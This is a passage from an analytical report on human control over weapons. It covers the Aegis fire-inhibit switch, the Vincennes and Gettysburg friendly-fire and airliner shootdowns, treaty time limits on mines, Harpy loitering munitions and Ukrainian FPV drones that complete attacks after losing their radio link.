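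The fire inhibit switch works below all this software. In Scharre's account, the ship's weapons cannot fire unless someone inserts a key and turns it from red to green. With the switch on red or the key removed, the hardware blocks every launch, so a software fault cannot override it.

The switch blocks all shots, including those at real missiles. A captain who distrusts only one rule or one track can deactivate that rule or order his crew not to engage that track. The switch is most useful when nobody understands what the system is doing. It also carries a risk that Patriot crews encountered in 2003, when an officer ordered launchers to ready and a battery in automatic mode fired. If Auto-Special were active and a track already met its conditions, turning the key to green would in effect order the system to fire.

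The switch controls launches only. It cannot bring back a missile that has left the ship.

### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, whose report was *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team could compare the crew's statements with data that Aegis had recorded.

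| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Electronic identification | A type of code that civilian and military aircraft both use | A military code, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The misidentification probably began when an operator left the device that reads transponder replies pointed at the airfield as the airliner flew away. The device may then have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After the operator reported a military code, others in the control room began to treat the track as an F-14. Fogarty's team concluded that at least one of them then unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which the team called "scenario fulfillment".

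The layout of the displays made the altitude mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position and heading but not its altitude. Operators read the altitude as a number on smaller displays and had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then the country's most senior military officer, reviewed the report and recommended putting altitude on the large screens.

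Captain Will Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire if the aircraft came within 20 miles. The superior agreed but told him to warn it first. The ship broadcast warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. Rogers let the aircraft come closer than 20 miles before he gave permission to fire. One officer told him that it might be a commercial flight, and he acknowledged the remark. According to Crowe, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was turning hard to bring a gun to bear on the boats.

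Human approval did not prevent the error because Rogers relied on his crew's description of the track, which differed from the data. The investigators wrote that he might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone. They still judged that he acted prudently, given what people told him and his belief that his ship was in danger. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the opposite problem, because it believed software that had misclassified the aircraft.

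A written rule might not have done better than the captain. Under the invented statement above, the system would not have fired at an airliner at 12,000 feet and 380 knots. But a statement for enemy fighters would need much wider limits on height and speed, and would depend more on identity. If an operator had entered the F-14 label by hand, the system would have acted on his mistake at once, without the minutes in which somebody could suggest that the aircraft was a commercial flight.

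### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the Truman's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Several F/A-18 Super Hornets were coming back to land. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with many of its conclusions blacked out.

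Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) places both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., apparently Greenwich time. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025) gives the gap between them, so the sequence was roughly this:

1. At 11:25 the Gettysburg fired an SM-2, its anti-aircraft missile, at the first Super Hornet. The two aircrew ejected before it hit.
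2. After 92 seconds, the ship fired on a second Super Hornet. The missile missed.
3. The crew was close to firing on a third when somebody aboard yelled "abort", and the attack stopped.

The investigators attributed the decision to engage to the ship's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, which implies that a person authorised the shots and that no doctrine statement triggered them automatically. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Hodges left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times (2025) says he left at the end of a standard two-year tour and that the public report does not say whether the Navy dismissed him for cause.

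His crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles because several sources of information had failed together. The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had broken down repeatedly. The Washington Times reports that a new watch had just come on duty unaware of the fault, so the jets appeared to the new operators as unknown contacts. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar, and observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

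The mistake was still avoidable. The investigators listed "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. A fighter lining up to land also normally flies much more slowly than a cruise missile, and a narrow doctrine statement can test for that difference.

### Who could have stopped the second shot

The launches were 92 seconds apart, longer than the minute or so the Patriot crew had for the Tornado, and this time there was new evidence. Around 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the display's sign for friendly aircraft, on what the group had taken for a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

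Word spread that the ship might be firing on its own side. But for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain, who appears to have been running the watch for the admiral's staff, did not order the ship to break off the engagement, cease fire or hold fire. Hold fire is the emergency order that also covers missiles in flight. By comparison, the missiles from the Vincennes took about 20 seconds to reach the airliner.

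TWZ reports that people called for a ceasefire and that the calls were "ignored or unheard". This need not contradict the finding about the battle watch captain, since the aircrew's plea was such a call and others may have joined in. But the report leaves open whether the calls went unheard, probably because of radios and noise, or were ignored, probably for reasons of authority or belief.

The investigators thought the people on watch across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the incident. They blamed a lack of "forceful backup", a Navy term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. According to Task & Purpose, they also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Retired Navy captain Bradley Martin told the site that subordinate commanders have some leeway, but their superiors must override orders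 that could be wrong or dangerous.

The Houthis had fired real missiles that night and the carrier had thousands of people aboard, which was a reason to hesitate before ordering a ceasefire, but that reason is weaker once someone on the friendly side reports being shot at. A short hold on the suspect tracks, with the ship still free to engage others, would have carried less risk than a general ceasefire. The crew managed something like this with the third jet, after someone inside the ship shouted. The chain of command above the ship had said nothing.

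Lack of practice probably made people slower to object. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the incident. Some people on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the missing backup and the lack of joint training and cohesion among the causes.

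### After the missile has left

The crew can still stop an SM-2 for a few seconds after launch, though some ways of stopping it, such as the fire inhibit switch, no longer work. The ship sends the missile corrections on the way to the target, and near the end it lights up the target with a radar beam whose reflection the missile follows. If the crew cuts off that beam early enough, the missile loses its guidance.

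*Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*, from the CSIS Missile Defense Project, reports that during a June 2017 test a sailor wrongly marked the incoming target as friendly in the Aegis system, and the SM-3 interceptor destroyed itself in flight. The failure shows that the designers of one Aegis weapon had let a target's label affect the missile after launch. It does not prove that the same label would have destroyed an SM-2, because the SM-3 is a different missile, meant for ballistic targets.

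Accounts differ on whether anybody on the Gettysburg stopped the second missile. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor in Series of Costly Navy Mishaps* (2025), a report on Military.com, says the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times says it "deactivated". The aircrew described a miss. The pilot lit his afterburners, delayed ejecting, and saw the missile's motor burn out. He felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind, before it exploded in the water. WHRO reports that the missile passed underneath the jet.

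The burned-out motor is not conclusive evidence, because an SM-2 normally coasts to its target after its fuel is gone and can still steer. *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*, an early report in The Maritime Executive, said the Navy was checking whether someone had shut off the guidance. Both versions could be true, since a missile that has lost guidance may still fly close to its target. But the pilot's manoeuvre may also have saved the jet, so it would be unwise to count this as a successful abort without a clearer record of who did what.

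The first jet's crew saw the missile launch and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned, they realised it was heading for them. According to a source quoted by The Maritime Executive, they ejected about three seconds before it struck. They had no control over the missile, and the people controlling it still believed they were shooting at a cruise missile.

We can work out how much time there is to stop a missile by counting back from impact. Suppose the missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target, a message takes eight seconds to pass from the person who sees the mistake to the operator, and the missile takes two seconds to respond. The person must then speak within ten seconds of launch. A faster abort button could save only part of the last two seconds. A direct radio link from the aircraft to the ship could save more, and a working friend-or-foe display could prevent the launch.

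The Navy has concentrated on improving the tactical picture and training crews. Since the incident, it has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. It also found that the fault between Aegis and the identification equipment affected ships across the fleet. A senior officer quoted by TWZ said that the software fix was still under way in December 2025. The repairs should give crews better grounds to doubt a wrong label before they fire. They help less after launch, when someone with the right information must reach the operator within seconds and be believed.

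## Mines and the Harpy loitering munition: weapons limited by area and time

An Aegis crew may have a few seconds to stop a missile after launch. Most mines cannot receive orders once armed, and the Israeli Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that dives into radars, can search for hours without supervision. Armies and treaty negotiators limit such weapons beforehand, by confining them to an area or making them stop working after a set time. Because these limits are fixed in advance, a weapon can remain active for hours or weeks after the reason for the attack has disappeared.

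### The Hague rules of 1907

Hague Convention VIII, which the US State Department's Office of the Historian publishes in full, deals with automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. The governments that drafted it conceded that they could not ban these mines, so they set conditions under which certain weapons had to become harmless:

- An unanchored mine, at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
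- An anchored mine, as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo, when it has missed its target.

The hour for an unanchored mine begins when control ends, so a crew could watch over a drifting mine all day before the hour began. For an anchored mine, the convention relies on position. The navy can warn ships about the mine only while it stays where the navy put it.

For anchored mines that stay on their anchors, governments promised only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, which the convention doesn't specify. If nobody was watching the mines any longer, governments had to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. After the war, each had to try to remove its own mines. Countries without suitable mines could convert their stocks "as soon as possible".

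The convention applies only if every country in the war has joined it. According to the abstract of *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure without contact. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines.

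### Thirty days and 120 days

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), published by UNMAS, the United Nations Mine Action Service, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery, rockets or aircraft can stay active. Each mine must have a mechanism that destroys it and a backup that makes it inoperable, such as a battery that runs down. Manufacturers must design the mines so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing, and no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

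For a field of 1,000 activated mines, the standard gives these upper limits:

| Time since the mines landed | Mines that could still be live |
|---|---|
| Before day 30 | Up to 1,000 |
| Day 30 | Up to 100 |
| Day 120 | 1 |

If 100 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable 99 of them, which is a failure rate of 1%. Multiplying this by the 10% failure rate for self-destruction gives 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one mine in 1,000. This assumes the two mechanisms fail independently. If extreme cold or a bad production batch damaged both, more mines could remain active.

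The figures are also a design standard, so the actual count in a field can differ. If each mine has a one in 1,000 chance of working on day 120, the chance that at least one of 1,000 still works is about 63%. An army that scattered 50,000 mines could leave 5,000 live on day 30 and about 50 on day 120. The 99 disabled mines in the smaller field still contain explosive. A farmer cannot tell them from the live one, so a clearance team has to treat all 100 as dangerous.

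These limits do little if a ceasefire comes early. If the two sides stop fighting on day five, all 1,000 mines may still be live. The protocol requires the parties to clear or maintain minefields "without delay" once active hostilities end. Because the mines cannot be disarmed by radio, the parties have to send people in.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard unless the army fences, marks and monitors the area and clears it before leaving. Mines guarded in this way don't need a timer. But if an enemy attack drives the guards away, the army's duty to monitor and clear the area lapses until it regains control, which may leave mines with neither guards nor a timer. The force that takes the ground must then protect civilians from the mines as far as it can.

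The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is looser. They need self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible", with a backup designed to disable the mine when it no longer serves its military purpose. A mine cannot detect that a nearby bridge has lost its importance, so someone has to guess in advance when that will happen. In 2006 the permitted "active life" of these mines was one of the two most controversial issues in further talks, according to a negotiating paper published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

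Most states have since joined a separate 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so the 30-day and 120-day figures matter mainly for states that have not. Neither treaty covers anti-ship mines at sea.

### Mines after a ceasefire in the Strait of Hormuz

Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked the country on February 28, 2026. US officials told The New York Times that when a ceasefire followed in April, Iran could not find all its mines and lacked the means to remove them quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Iran’s untraced mines in Strait of Hormuz*. NDTV Profit's *Iran Can't Find Its Own Mines In The Strait of Hormuz* says Iran could not find them all because small-boat crews laid them without a clear chain of command and did not systematically record every position, and because some of the mines could drift.

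This account comes largely from officials of the country Iran was fighting. Mines were not the only obstacle to shipping, as Iran closed the strait again within hours of the ceasefire because of Israeli strikes on Lebanon. But even a firm decision by Iran to reopen it would not have disarmed the mines. US intelligence identified two types, a moored mine with acoustic sensors and a mine that lies on the seabed and is hard to find by sonar. The Hague convention's rules for contact mines do not clearly cover either type.

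*The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) reports that in late August US Central Command said the transit routes were free of mines after four and a half months of clearance. President Trump claimed the whole strait was clear, while Tehran claimed that only it knew where the mines were. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz* relays a report that special forces did part of the work in secret. A 30-day self-destruct timer, if it had worked, would have removed most of the danger by May. Without one, the mines were limited only by their position, which does not help anyone who has lost the record of where they were laid.

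### How Harpy finds a radar

A loitering munition is an expendable drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before it attacks. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, describe an attack that runs roughly as follows:

1. Before launch, the operator chooses a search area and the radar frequencies that count as a target.
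2. Harpy flies to the area along a programmed route or by satellite navigation.
3. It circles there while its seeker checks for radar signals in the chosen frequency bands.
4. If a signal matches, Harpy homes in on the emitter and destroys it, without needing anybody's approval.
5. If the radar shuts down during the attack, Harpy can break off and go back to circling.

IAI advertises that crews can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is. The crews authorise attacks on a class of emitters inside an area, and the weapon selects the individual radar, which makes it an autonomous weapon system by the Pentagon's definition. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups Harpy-type munitions with Patriot and Aegis. Bode and Watts say that outsiders cannot verify whether or when armed forces use Harpy this way.

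CNAS's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) called the Harpy the only loitering weapon then in use that searched a wide area and attacked by itself. The article described this as puzzling, because the technology was decades old and not very sophisticated. Taiwan has since developed a similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang. According to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), it can stay airborne for five hours and may be able to attack without direct supervision.

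Sources disagree about how long Harpy can fly. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, drawing on Scharre's *Army of None*, gives it 2.5 hours of search time, while Bode and Watts cite IAI for nine hours. The figures may refer to different versions, since the later Harpy NG has more endurance than the original. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a description that gives the NG nine hours. Even 2.5 hours is long for a homing weapon. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, detonates about four and a half minutes after launch. Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, writes that homing munitions like it generally cannot be recalled either. However, much less can change in four minutes than in nine hours.

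If a Harpy NG does not find its target, it can attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area, depending on how the crew programmed it. A secondary target extends the weapon's authority to attack, while ditching ends it, although the falling weapon could still hurt people on the ground. The original Harpy's behaviour is less certain. Weapons Parade, an enthusiasts' website, says that it destroys itself when its fuel runs out, which is plausible for an expendable weapon, but the site is weak evidence.

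It is also unclear whether the launching side can recall a Harpy. Scharre defines weapons of this kind as ones in which no human can intervene. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, describes "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and mentions neither an abort command nor a recall. But Bode and Watts report that IAI developed a data link in the early 2000s so that an operator could designate targets remotely. Such a link could presumably also carry a recall order, but that doesn't show that IAI included a recall function or that every customer bought the link.

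The enemy radar crew, however, may be able to make the munition turn away by switching off their transmitter. This is partly a success for the side that launched it, since a silent radar cannot guide missiles at its aircraft. The crew must then stay off the air until the munition leaves or runs out of fuel, because it may attack again as soon as they transmit.

### Waving off the attack

IAI's Harop, first shown in 2009, has a camera and a two-way data link. The operator picks a target from the video, approves the attack and can abort it, after which the same munition can attack again. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* says that a satellite link lets operators select targets throughout its six-hour flight.

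The smaller Mini Harpy, which IAI unveiled in 2019, combines this camera with a radar seeker. MilitaryLeak's *IAI Mini Harpy loitering munition* (2019), which repeats the company's announcement, says that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can call off the attack. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) also lists abort and re-attack among the weapon's features, but doesn't say how late an operator can abort.

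At its listed speed of 200 knots, the munition covers roughly 100 metres a second. If the operator takes two seconds to react and the link and controls take another second, the operator must notice a problem, such as a child beside the target, while the munition is still at least 300 metres away. The munition also needs room to pull out of its dive, which adds to that distance.

Whether an operator watches a Mini Harpy attack may depend on which sensor guides it. According to Watts and Bode, the weapon can reportedly attack a transmitting radar fully autonomously, but needs an operator using the camera to attack a target that emits nothing. An IAI executive quoted in Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* said that the company designed it for targets that "blink" for a few seconds and that it destroys them "within seconds". An operator may still be able to abort a fully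 autonomous attack, but would have little time to assess the target and find a reason to do so.

A wave-off also does not end the mission, because the munition goes back to circling and can strike something else. To withdraw all authority to attack, the operator would have to keep the munition away from targets until its fuel ran out or put it down somewhere safe. The wait would be short for a Mini Harpy, whose 2025 brochure lists an endurance of one hour, although Janes reported 120 minutes when IAI announced the weapon.

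### What the limits guarantee

A time limit based on fuel or a battery has advantages over a radio order. An enemy cannot jam it, nobody has to prove their authority to end the mission, and it still works if headquarters is destroyed. Commanders can also plan around it. If the last munition must come down by 3 p.m., they can send their own radar into the area at 4 p.m. without exposing it to a weapon that cannot distinguish it from enemy radar.

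With an area limit, the user knows roughly where force may occur. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives this as one reason why fixed air defences such as Phalanx have raised fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. Their position restricts where they can act, and the operator can get to know the surroundings. Harpy's operator must rely on what he knew about a distant area before launch. The limit also depends on navigation. If satellite signals are jammed or falsified, the aircraft may search the wrong place, much as a moored mine may drift out of its area if its cable breaks.

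Harpy has a third limit because each munition destroys itself when it attacks, so 12 munitions can make at most 12 attacks. A vehicle with a gun and a full magazine can attack repeatedly.

Shelby Smith, a legal writer quoted by Jensen, argues that limits on range may "afford an element of control without the need for human monitoring". Such limits do control where and for how long the weapon can attack, but within them the operator's information becomes increasingly out of date. Bode and Watts cite the campaign group Article 36 for the view that control declines as the area grows and the search gets longer.

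Suppose that about once every 90 hours, something happens in an area that would make an attack there wrong. The chance that it happens during a 2.5-hour search is about 3%. For a nine-hour search, the chance is about 10%. If the operator also doubles the area, and with it the rate of such events, the chance rises to about 18%. The 90-hour figure is invented, and real rates would be much lower over empty desert than over a town.

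### When the situation changes inside the area

Suppose a force launches 12 Harpys at 6 a.m. with enough fuel for nine hours, and none of them can receive a recall order. By 10 a.m., four have attacked radars and the two governments have agreed to an immediate ceasefire. The other eight can still attack and break the ceasefire until 3 p.m., even though the limits on area and time are working as planned.

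The governments could let the ceasefire begin at 3 p.m., but other people may be killed before then. The launching side could instead warn the enemy to keep its radars silent in that area until 3 p.m. Because of how Harpy responds to a lost signal, the people it was meant to attack would in effect be giving it the order to stop. But the enemy would have to switch off its air defences on the word of a government that was bombing it that morning, and many commanders would suspect a trick.

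Harpy's seeker also cannot detect a surrender. If a radar crew gives up and switches off the equipment, they are probably safe from Harpy, but only because the signal has stopped. If they walk out with their hands up and leave the radar running, the signal doesn't change. The radar may still be a lawful target, but the crew members standing next to it no longer are.

The enemy might also drive a mobile radar to a hospital two hours after launch. Harpy would still receive a matching signal from inside the area. The attackers' estimate of civilian harm might then be badly wrong, and if they learned of the move they might have a legal duty to cancel the attack, but they would have no way to do so. An operator with a working link to a Harop might see the hospital on the video and abort the attack. The operator would still have to be told about a ceasefire, because it might not change anything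 visible on the ground.

Planners can reduce the risk to hospitals by drawing the search area to exclude known ones with a wide margin. This protects a hospital that was on the map at launch but not a field hospital that opens at noon, and it gives the enemy a safe place to put its radars. A shorter search helps with all three changes. If the force launched three groups of four Harpys in turn, each with enough fuel for three hours, a ceasefire at 10 a.m. would leave at most the second group in the air, and only until noon. The third group would still be on its trucks, where an ordinary order could stop it. But the force would have fewer munitions over the area at any one time, and a radar crew could outlast each group by staying silent for three hours.

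The 1907 rule for drifting mines suggests another arrangement, in which the time limit starts when control is lost. A munition could keep searching while its operator was in contact but lose its permission to attack soon after contact failed, as some software permissions expire unless someone renews them. In the ceasefire example, the operator could then end the mission by cutting the link. An enemy could also end it by jamming the link, which is a strong reason for an army to prefer a weapon that doesn't need one.

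## Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after the radio link is lost

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. In Ukraine, both armies load these drones with explosives and fly them into vehicles, trenches and people. The pilot can turn the drone away while the radio link works, but the link often fails in the last few hundred metres. Developers on both sides have therefore written software, called terminal guidance or last-mile targeting, that completes the attack on the target the pilot chose. Once the link is lost, nobody can stop the attack.

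### Why jamming pushed both sides towards autonomy

A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by broadcasting stronger noise on the same frequencies. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, a hill or building can block the signal as the drone descends.

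Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50 per cent. Each failure wastes a drone and the crew's time. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from the summer of 2026, reports that a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches for jamming, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack.

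According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russian developers also countered jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, probably because they did not want to wait for machine vision to mature. Ukraine then raced to catch up. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot keeps the video and the controls until impact, unless the cable breaks. The pilot can therefore still call off the attack, which is impossible once a drone using terminal guidance has lost its radio link.

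### From lock-on to impact

CSIS describes two Ukrainian products in some detail. One is the VGI-9, a widely used targeting system. The other is a module from a company called The Fourth Law, which costs about $50 to $100 and fits between the rails that hold the drone's front camera. An attack with such a system runs roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area by video. If jamming interrupts the flight, the VGI-9 has a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone is through the jammed zone. At this stage the drone has no target.
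2. The pilot finds a target, such as a truck, in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch.
3. The software locks on. One algorithm tracks the truck in the camera image while another flies the drone towards it.
4. The link fails because the drone has entered a jammed zone or dropped behind an obstacle.
5. The drone flies on and hits the truck.

A stop order is certain to work only before step 2, when the pilot can still choose not to use the switch. After lock-on, a VGI-9 pilot with a working link can make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest. CSIS does not mention a command that cancels the lock. Other systems may have one, and a small correction might be enough to make the drone miss a truck. But no stop order can reach the drone after the link fails.

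Suppose the pilot locks on at 1,000 metres, a jammer blocks the radio link over the last 300 metres, and the drone flies at 30 metres a second. The drone reaches the jammed zone after about 23 seconds and the target 10 seconds later. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, so the pilot must send any cancel command within about 20 seconds of lock-on. If an officer's order takes five seconds to reach the pilot, the officer must give it within about 15 seconds of lock-on.

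Better software can lengthen the time a drone flies without a pilot's control. CSIS says that the range of target recognition has increased from 300 metres to an average of 1,000 in combat, and to 2,000 in good conditions. If a pilot locks on at 2,000 metres and immediately loses the link, the drone flies for more than a minute beyond the pilot's control. In that time a civilian car could pull up beside the target, and the pilot would not know because the failed link also carried the video.

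Under the Pentagon's directive, a Ukrainian drone that continues its attack after losing the radio link is still semi-autonomous, and even the 2012 rule on lost communications would have allowed it to finish.

### Hit rates with and without the software

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews, in which people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct, but CSIS did not run a trial. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, cites preliminary results from one brigade whose rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent when it used his products. CSIS had also interviewed Azhnyuk, so the two reports are not fully independent.

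Others who have tried the technology are much less impressed. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said it worked well enough on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but quadcopters had trouble following moving targets and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was unfinished and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. His account is more credible than a manufacturer's because he has no product to sell, but he speaks for only one unit.

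These accounts conflict with manufacturers' advertising. CSIS repeats claims that the VGI-9 can strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h and that a kit called ZIR locks on from a kilometre away. Different cameras may explain part of the gap, since many FPV drones carry cheap analogue ones. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the 2025 CSIS paper, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones comes from marketing.

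Drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", which means that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench somewhere, though not necessarily where it does the most damage, so a hit rate of 80 per cent doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the tanks were destroyed. The published figures also don't compare the same pilots attacking similar targets with and without the software. Units may have given the new modules to their best pilots, or used them against easier targets. The software very probably helps against a large, stationary object behind a local jammer, but the 80 per cent figure is best treated as what makers and some users report in good conditions.

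These figures also don't show how often a drone hits the wrong thing after it has locked on. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian combat footage, published in January 2024, in which a Lancet-3 loitering munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. Russia wasted a munition in this case, but a drone making the same mistake could hit a civilian car. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, and that patch changes when a vehicle drives into shadow or under trees. Azhnyuk says his newer software stays locked on because it recognises the object itself.

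### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian bombers on their airfields with 117 FPV drones. Agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks, whose drivers did not know about the attack. When the trucks parked near the bases, the SBU opened the cabin roofs by remote control. The SBU named the bases as Olenya, Belaya, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds a fifth target, Ukrainka, which escaped because the munitions exploded on the way there.

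The targets were military equipment at fixed sites, and planners had chosen them long before the attack. Kohanets's *Mysterious Ukrainian Couple Behind SBU’s Operation Spiderweb* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of how the pilots learned their targets. They trained for long days without knowing what they would attack. On the day of the attack, in a control room in Ukraine, SBU chief Vasyl Maliuk showed them maps of the airfields and diagrams of the weak points on each type of aircraft. Espreso's *Inside strategy* describes an SBU photograph that marks the Tu-22M3 bomber's central fuel tank as an aim point.

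According to this account, the planners chose the airfields, the types of aircraft and the places to hit in advance. The pilots seem to have picked individual aircraft from the live video, at least while they had a signal. This arrangement suits attacks on bombers, which are parked in the open but may be moved overnight.

The pilots controlled the drones over Russian mobile phone networks. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists also use, kept the drones stable while commands arrived late. Janes found from the released footage that the program could also fly the drones to preset waypoints, and thinks pilots then probably steered them by hand into particular aircraft.

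The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* says that some drones lost the signal and switched to a pre-planned route "using AI", and that the warhead went off automatically when a drone reached and touched a specific target. It does not say how many drones did this or whether any of them hit an aircraft.

That description fits two different systems. An autopilot could have flown the drone to stored coordinates, where an ordinary contact fuse set off the charge. Or onboard software could have recognised a bomber in the camera image and steered towards its fuel tank. The second version has attracted more attention, partly because of reports that engineers trained the software on old bombers in a Ukrainian museum. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* attributes that story to the outlet Clash Report,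 not to an official. Just Security says the drones could identify and prioritise targets by themselves. CSIS considers some AI assistance likely but finds no public confirmation that the drones carried out autonomous strikes. The SBU's statement supports only the claims that the drones followed a planned route and that their warheads detonated automatically.

Maliuk could have called off the whole operation by leaving the roofs closed. After launch, he could have told the pilots in the room to turn away, and every drone with a working connection could have responded, but those already on the backup route would have continued. The risk of being unable to stop them was fairly small here, because parked bombers are plainly military and the trucks were close enough to keep the flights short.

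Sources disagree about the damage. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) first wrote that its drones had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them. Its later page, *June 1, 2025*, counts all 41 as destroyed. Daily Sabah gives President Volodymyr Zelensky's estimate, and Ukrinform's *Ukraine updates assessment of mission targeting Russian bombers* gives that of Andriy Kovalenko, who heads a state centre against disinformation. Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) gives a senior NATO official's figures, and Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) gives those of two American officials. Janes made its own count by matching the videos to satellite images.

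| Who counted | Destroyed | Hit or damaged, including destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU, first statement | Most of 41 | 41 |
| SBU, later page | 41 | 41 |
| Zelensky | About half of 41 | 41 |
| Kovalenko | At least 13 | No total given |
| NATO official | At least 10 to 13 | 40 |
| US officials | Around 10 | Up to 20 |
| Janes | 12 | 14, and possibly 8 more |

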